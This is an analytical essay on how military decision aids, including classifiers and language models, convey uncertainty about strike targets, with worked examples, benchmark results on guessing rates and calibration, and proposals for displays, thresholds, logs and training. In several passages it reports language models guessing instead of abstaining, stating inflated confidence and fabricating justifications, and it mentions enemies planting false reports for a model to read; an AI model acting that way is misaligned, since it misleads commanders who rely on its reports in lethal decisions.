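Suppose a classifier sorts vehicles in drone images into missile launchers, fuel trucks and farm machines. For one image, it gives the three classes raw scores of 3, 1 and 0. A standard formula called softmax converts these scores into numbers that add up to 1. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of all three. The launcher gets about 0.84, the fuel truck 0.11 and the farm machine 0.04.

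These shares look like probabilities, but the formula doesn't tie them to how often the classifier is right. Training adjusts the classifier to put a larger share on the correct label, and keeps pushing that share towards 1 even after the classifier has learned to pick the right label. Large networks therefore tend to be overconfident.

The usual repair is temperature scaling. Developers divide all the raw scores by one number, the temperature, which they choose so that the shares match the observed frequencies as closely as possible on labelled images kept out of the training. With a temperature of 2, the scores above become 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and the launcher's share falls from 0.84 to 0.63. The order of the classes stays the same, so the classifier makes as many mistakes as before, but with lower confidence.

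Conformal prediction uses the same kind of test data to produce a list of labels instead of a number. Developers set the cut-off for a label so that the list includes the true label for, say, 90% of the test images. If that cut-off were 0.20, the list for this image would be "missile launcher or fuel truck", since the rescaled shares are 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. The 90% is an average, though, so the lists could miss the true label much more often at night or in fog.

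Both repairs work only while new images resemble the test images. The classifier's scores for the three classes also have to add up to 1 even when the object belongs to none of them, and for a good decoy most of that total will go to "launcher". In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition forces reported destroying roughly 100 Iraqi mobile missile launchers. The Gulf War Air Power Survey, a study for the US Air Force, later concluded that most of these had probably been decoys, tanker trucks or other objects that looked like launchers on the sensors.

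Suppose that in testing, 80 of every 100 vehicles that the classifier rated 0.80 were launchers. The enemy then puts out one convincing decoy for every launcher. The classifier now gives the same rating to 80 launchers, 80 decoys and 20 other vehicles, so only 44% are launchers. Analysts could recalibrate the 0.80 to 0.44, but the enemy can change the number of decoys faster than analysts can find out what past strikes hit.

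### Where a language model's percentage comes from

A language model writes its answer piece by piece, calculating a probability for each possible next piece of text. These probabilities concern wording, so they don't measure the chance that a claim is true. If a user asks how confident the model is, it generates its reply the same way. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that the model has learned how people express confidence, but not how often they are right when they do.

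That paper argues for a different kind of model, built on quantitative data, but other research is more favorable to language models. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a pattern of activity inside the models that tracked fairly well whether their answers were right. A separate, almost unrelated pattern tracked the confidence they stated. When the researchers used the first pattern to adjust the stated confidence, calibration error fell substantially in every model they tested. An armed force would need access to a model's internal activity to do this, which it may not have if it rents a commercial model.

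A simpler repair is to relabel the stated percentages, as Mandel and Barnes did with analysts' forecasts, but this helps little when the model gives nearly the same figure every time. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small language models give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. An aid in a vehicle with no network connection might have to run on a model about that size.

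Developers can also train models out of this habit. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method that uses a model's own attempts at a question to set the confidence it should learn to state. Across 16 benchmarks, the models became better calibrated and better at separating their right answers from their wrong ones. The benchmarks were academic, and the training would not protect a model against an enemy who plants false reports in the material it reads.

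### How current models do in tests

One basic test is whether a model will answer "I don't know" instead of guessing. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and engineering. Its guessing rate is the share of questions a model answered wrongly, rather than partially or not at all, out of all those it didn't answer correctly. In autumn 2026 this rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon. It was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

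The guessing rate isn't the chance that an answer is wrong, because it leaves out everything the model got right. Two invented models with rates of 59% and 4% show the difference over 100 questions:

| | Right | Wrong | No answer | Share of answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 68 | 19 | 13 | 78% |
| Model B | 50 | 2 | 48 | 96% |

If a right answer earns a point and a wrong one loses a point, as in Artificial Analysis's combined score, Model A scores 49 and Model B scores 48. If a wrong answer loses three points, because it does three times as much harm as a right one does good, Model A scores 11 and Model B scores 44. A staff officer looking for leads might prefer Model A, while a commander about to fire should prefer Model B.

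A model can know a lot and still guess rarely. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest combined score on the test, 54. Guessing rates can also change quickly between releases. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a guessing rate of 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for the later GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. If a military service measures an aid's guessing rate when buying it, the next software update may therefore raise or lower that rate.

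#### Stated probabilities

In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues asked 15 models 200 four-option multiple-choice questions and had them state the probability that each answer was right. Picking answers at random and always stating 25% would give a Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the models did worse. The two best, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, both scored 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested.

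The Gemini model and the volunteer had nearly the same Brier score, but this one person knew better which answers to doubt. An adviser to a commander needs that ability as much as knowledge. The scores were close because a Brier score also depends on how often the answers are right, and the model was right more often. It was right 82.7% of the time and would have scored 0.143 if it had given that figure for every answer, so its separate probabilities improved the score by 0.04. The volunteer was right 70.5% of the time and would have scored 0.208 in the same way, so the volunteer's probabilities improved the score by 0.10.

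Language models' stated confidence is least reliable on hard questions. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, most of them from 2024 and 2025. Their confidence averaged 88%, and they were right only 79% of the time. On easy tests they were underconfident. In the hardest version of one task, which was to guess a person's age at death to within a year, their stated confidence was 34%, but the true chance of success was under 10%.

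Taking nine points off every figure would correct the average but make the figures for easy cases worse. A service would have to recalibrate an aid separately for easy and hard cases, so it would need a way to tell which kind a new case is. Models that reason step by step before answering were much better calibrated on that task, with an average calibration error of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the others.

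#### Words

The meaning of "likely" in an aid's output depends on what the model has learned from human writing. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to put numbers on 11 probability expressions and compared the answers with averages from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do. They differed most from people on "possible", which the models put at about 51% on average and people at about 37%.

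The models also gave somewhat higher probabilities than people did for nearly every expression except "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The gap may be a little wider for negative words such as "unlikely", though the evidence for that is weak. So if an aid writes that an ambush is "unlikely", the word may stand for a higher probability than the officer reading it assumes.

Petridis and colleagues also gave each model a number, asked it for a fitting word, and later asked it to turn the word back into a number. The leading models returned numbers close to the originals, but a few others did no better than chance. Such errors matter when one AI system summarises another's report. Designers can avoid them by keeping the number with the report and using ordinary software to look up the official word for it.

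Petridis and colleagues cite earlier work by Belem and others, in which models gave the same expression of uncertainty a higher probability when it came with a statement they rated as true. The effect was much larger than in people. A model that summarises an analyst's doubts about a launcher might therefore understate them if everything else in its files points to a launcher.

### One launcher, five advisories

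Suppose a drone has photographed a long vehicle under netting beside a farm, and the aid calculates a 0.70 probability that it is a mobile missile launcher. Hitting a launcher is worth 20 points to the force, hitting anything else costs 60, and holding back is worth nothing. The force's decision threshold is then 60/80, or 0.75. The aid could put its finding to the commander in five ways:

| Form | Advisory |
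|---|---|
| Bare recommendation | Do not strike vehicle 12. |
| Directive 203 phrase | Vehicle 12 is likely a missile launcher. |
| Number with a range | Vehicle 12: 70% launcher (range 60–80%). |
| Number beside the threshold | Vehicle 12: 70% launcher. Your threshold for a strike is 75%. |
| Evidence, age and what would change it | One drone image, 25 minutes old, matches a launcher. No radio signals. Decoys reported nearby. A radar pass in 10 minutes would move the estimate to about 90% or 30%. |

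*The bare recommendation* is the quickest to read. Few people propose it as a way of conveying uncertainty, but it is all the commander gets when an aid ranks courses of action, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe current systems doing, and a busy staff passes on only the top one. The commander then has to accept both the aid's identification and someone else's view of the acceptable risk. The commander would also see "Do not strike" if the probability were 0.05, when another look at the vehicle would probably waste time.

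*The Directive 203 phrase* is familiar to officers, but they have to remember the official probability range for "likely". The 75% threshold lies inside that range, so a commander who wants to strike can take the phrase as permission.

*The number with a range* is one of the displays Pfaff (2026) suggests in *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph. Pfaff wants systems to convey the limits of their knowledge, for example through confidence intervals, in a way that prompts people to look for other explanations. But the reader has to know what the range measures. "60–80%" could be read as the spread between several versions of the classifier or as how far new evidence could move the estimate, which in this example is 30% to 90%. In either case, a commander who has to decide immediately should use the 70%, but a bold one may use the 80%, which is above the threshold.

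*The number beside the threshold* builds on another of Pfaff's ideas. He suggests measuring how useful an AI system's hypothesis is for action by comparing it with the commander's action threshold, which he accepts is partly subjective. Pfaff offers this as a way to evaluate systems, but an aid could also show the comparison on screen. The commander would have to declare a threshold beforehand and notice if the stakes had changed since. Unlike the two-message aid in the theoretical example, this display keeps the exact number, so a commander can still combine it with a lookout's report. But a commander who sees the exact number can also act on a private threshold lower than the declared one. The display can't prevent that, and only makes the departure from the declared threshold obvious to the commander and anyone who reads the log.

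*The statement of evidence* resembles what British intelligence guidance requires of analysts. It takes the most effort to read, because the reader has to weigh several facts without an overall rating.

Waiting for a radar pass may be worth the time. Suppose the pass has a two-in-three chance of raising the probability to 0.90 and a one-in-three chance of lowering it to 0.30. Striking now loses the force 4 points on average. Waiting gains 8 points on average, provided the vehicle stays where it is, because the commander then strikes only if the probability rises to 0.90, where a strike is worth 12 points.

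The same sentence can give a bold commander a reason to wait. With a private reward of 20 points for striking, this commander's threshold is 0.50. Striking immediately is worth 16 points to them and waiting is worth about 21, because a strike after a good radar result brings the same reward with fewer failures. The commander does better by waiting unless the chance that the vehicle leaves is above 25%. Given only the probability and the threshold, they would have struck immediately. If the service also rewards speed, the advantage of waiting shrinks.

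Having a language model write the evidence statement adds risks. *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025), a report for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), warns that such models can fabricate justifications and make users more willing to accept wrong recommendations. Longer explanations also raise people's confidence in a model's answer whether or not it is right, according to work by Steyvers and others that Petridis and colleagues cite. The aid should therefore take each item in the statement, such as the age of the image, directly from the sensor records, and keep the statement short.

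### When the aid should give no probability

An aid should decline to give a probability when it has no sound basis for one, most clearly when data is missing or outdated. It should also decline when an image or report is unlike anything in the tests, which software can sometimes detect by comparing new inputs with the training data. Pfaff recommends tracking how often inputs fall outside that data. A deceptive enemy makes such inputs harder to detect, since a good decoy looks like an ordinary input.

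Questions about the future are more disputed. In *From Reliability to Fit*, a commentary that accompanies the monograph, Pfaff (2026) borrows a distinction between puzzles, which have a right answer that more data can reveal, and mysteries, which have none. Identifying a vehicle is a puzzle, so past accuracy is a fair reason to trust a classifier. Pfaff considers enemy intent and the merit of a plan mysteries. A record of past results is least helpful for mysteries, because a failed plan may have been the best one available and a successful one may have relied on a false pattern in the data.

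This is right about whether a plan was the best available, but too sweeping about other predictions. "The battery will move before dawn" also depends on the enemy's choices, yet someone can check it the next morning, and Canadian intelligence analysts were well calibrated on forecasts about political and military events. A better reason for abstaining is that wars are rare and differ from one another. Probasco and colleagues would give extra scrutiny to any prediction that doesn't rest on well-understood physical laws and directly applicable data, as a prediction of a ballistic missile's impact point does. They also point out that few models of combat that go beyond physics have ever been adequately validated.

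An aid that abstains should display this and the reason, for example "no estimate: no tests on snow-covered vehicles", instead of defaulting to 50%. The leading models in *ConfidenceBench* made a similar mistake on questions that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. They tended to state 25%, the chance of guessing correctly among four options, which looks the same as a 25% based on evidence.

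*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* argues that language models have no natural way to abstain, because developers train them to continue text. The 4% guessing rate of Gemini 4 Argon shows that developers can teach models to abstain. It is harder to decide how often an aid should abstain. If it abstains on half of all contacts, officers will stop consulting it, and an enemy who learns what makes it abstain can trigger this when officers most need an answer.

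A bold commander might also treat an abstention as permission, since the aid did not advise against the strike. A service could prevent this with a rule that an abstention does not change the threshold. The commander would then have to reach 75% using other evidence, and record that evidence.

### Changing the procedure instead of the screen

Several proposals would change what happens before, during and after the decision, rather than the display. One is to fix the threshold before the operation, when nobody yet knows which targets will appear or who would get the credit. CSET offers broader advice, that commanders set when, where and in what context their forces may use an aid, and prepare those forces to change the software's settings as conditions and risk tolerance change.

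The objection is that a fixed threshold can make a commander lose the initiative. Suppose the vehicle by the farm starts raising what looks like a missile, and failing to stop a real launch would mean a loss of 100 points. Striking would be the better choice at any probability above one in three, so a commander who kept to a 75% threshold would wait too long. Commanders can answer most of this objection by declaring several thresholds in advance, such as one for a parked vehicle and one for a vehicle preparing to fire. They could change the threshold on the spot for anything nobody foresaw, and give a reason in a sentence.

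A commander who wants to strike could also declare a low threshold at the start, but that choice would at least be visible, and a superior could refuse to approve it.

#### The commander's own estimate first

A service could require commanders to record their own probability estimate before the aid shows its figure. This should reduce over-deference, because people who have already formed a view are harder to mislead. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested several designs that made people think for themselves, including one that asked for an answer before the AI's advice appeared. People followed wrong advice less often with these designs than with simple explanations, though they gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most.

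The drawback of answering before seeing the advice is that people also tend to keep wrong answers when the advice is right. A bold commander who has typed "launcher, 90%" in front of the staff may find it embarrassing to accept the aid's 70%. An intelligence officer who gets no credit for the strike might be a better person to record the estimate. Recording an estimate first also takes time, so it suits planning a strike better than responding to a missile already in the air.

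#### Logs

CSET recommends that each unit have a responsible AI officer to document flaws in AI systems and mistakes by users, much as the services already report accidents. But incident reports can't show how often the aid was right. Measuring that would take a log of every advisory and its outcome. Directive 3000.09, the main American rule on autonomous weapons, doesn't require such a log because, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out, it doesn't cover decision aids.

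Officers who know that investigators will read the log may write entries to satisfy them. They might follow every recommendation, or share their real doubts only by telephone. Doctors who fear lawsuits order unnecessary tests for similar reasons. Software can record the advisory, the time and the order automatically, which limits both the extra work and the room for slanted entries. The American services also run safety investigations after accidents, in which they promise some witnesses that their statements won't lead to punishment. A separate inquiry handles discipline. Armed forces could protect logs of AI advice in the same way for ordinary mistakes, but they could hardly do so for a strike that may have broken the law.

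Pfaff describes a related dilemma about blame. If a service holds commanders responsible for what they should have known, they may avoid systems that they can't fully understand. If it holds them responsible only for what they could have known, people can use the system's opacity to excuse their own failures. A log of what was on the screen would narrow the gap between these two standards, because a commander who saw "decoys reported nearby" could not later claim ignorance.

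#### Judging the decision as well as the result

Results are a poor measure of judgment when commanders make few big decisions. In the earlier worked example, a commander without a boldness reward succeeded in 80% of attacks, and the bold one in 70%. If each made ten attacks, the bold commander would do at least as well as the other about 40% of the time through luck. Promotion boards may also misjudge the reasoning once they know the result. In 1988 Jonathan Baron and John Hershey found that people rated the same decision as better thought out when it turned out well.

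Pfaff takes up eight criteria that Douglas Peters and colleagues used to assess command decisions: appropriateness, correctness, timeliness, completeness, relevance, confidence, outcome consistency and criticality. Several of these would help a promotion board judge a decision by more than its result, especially completeness, which measures whether the commander considered the relevant features of the situation. But correctness and outcome consistency depend on what happened afterwards. Confidence measures how sure the commander was, so a board that used it would reward officers for appearing certain. A service that wants to weaken the reward for boldness should leave confidence out and have reviewers grade the decision before they learn how it ended.

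In *Trust in AI*, a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, Balis and O'Neill (2022) give a broader reason for changing how officers advance. They argue that trust in military AI depends on a system's purpose, inputs, process and outputs, but most critically on the organisation around it. In their view, armed forces have to rethink command structures, training and career management, as well as improving data and explanations. They want commanders who can both work with an AI system and challenge it. Their evidence comes from interviews and existing research, so it shows what experts expect but doesn't test whether a different career system would change decisions.

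#### Training and certification

CSET also recommends that operators train on an aid's limits, that those who take part in lethal operations pass an examination for their role, and that units renew their certification regularly. Pfaff similarly proposes continuing calibration cycles in which operators, developers and the institution's authorities check whether a system still fits the conditions in which people use it. Repeated checks make sense because software's guessing rate can change with a new release. CSET's proposal focuses on operators, but the commander who gives the order needs the training at least as much.

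Training people to judge probabilities seems to help somewhat. Friedman's two-minute lesson helped officials a little. In the Good Judgment Project, training that took less than an hour improved volunteers' Brier scores by 6% to 11% in each of four years. Nobody in either group had a career reason to give a high number, so training may do less for an officer who has such a reason.

A very reliable aid creates a different training problem. Pfaff cites an argument by John Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention to it. Airport baggage screeners almost never see a real weapon, so airports keep them attentive by inserting pictures of weapons into the X-ray images. An armed force could similarly insert faulty advisories into exercises, though doing so in operations would be reckless.

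#### Whether this would make commanders timid

The broadest objection is that this recording and reviewing would teach officers to wait for permission. Superiors who can see every threshold and estimate as it appears will be tempted to intervene, which would undo the freedom mission command gives subordinates. A service could reduce the temptation by releasing the log to superiors only after the operation, except where the law or the rules of engagement require approval beforehand.

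Commanders would still lose some initiative, and a service might reasonably decide that this loss is too great. It could then lower the declared threshold from 75% to, for example, 60%. Commanders would strike more often. The service would have to accept openly that, with a calibrated aid, up to 40% of the strikes at the new limit would hit something other than a launcher.
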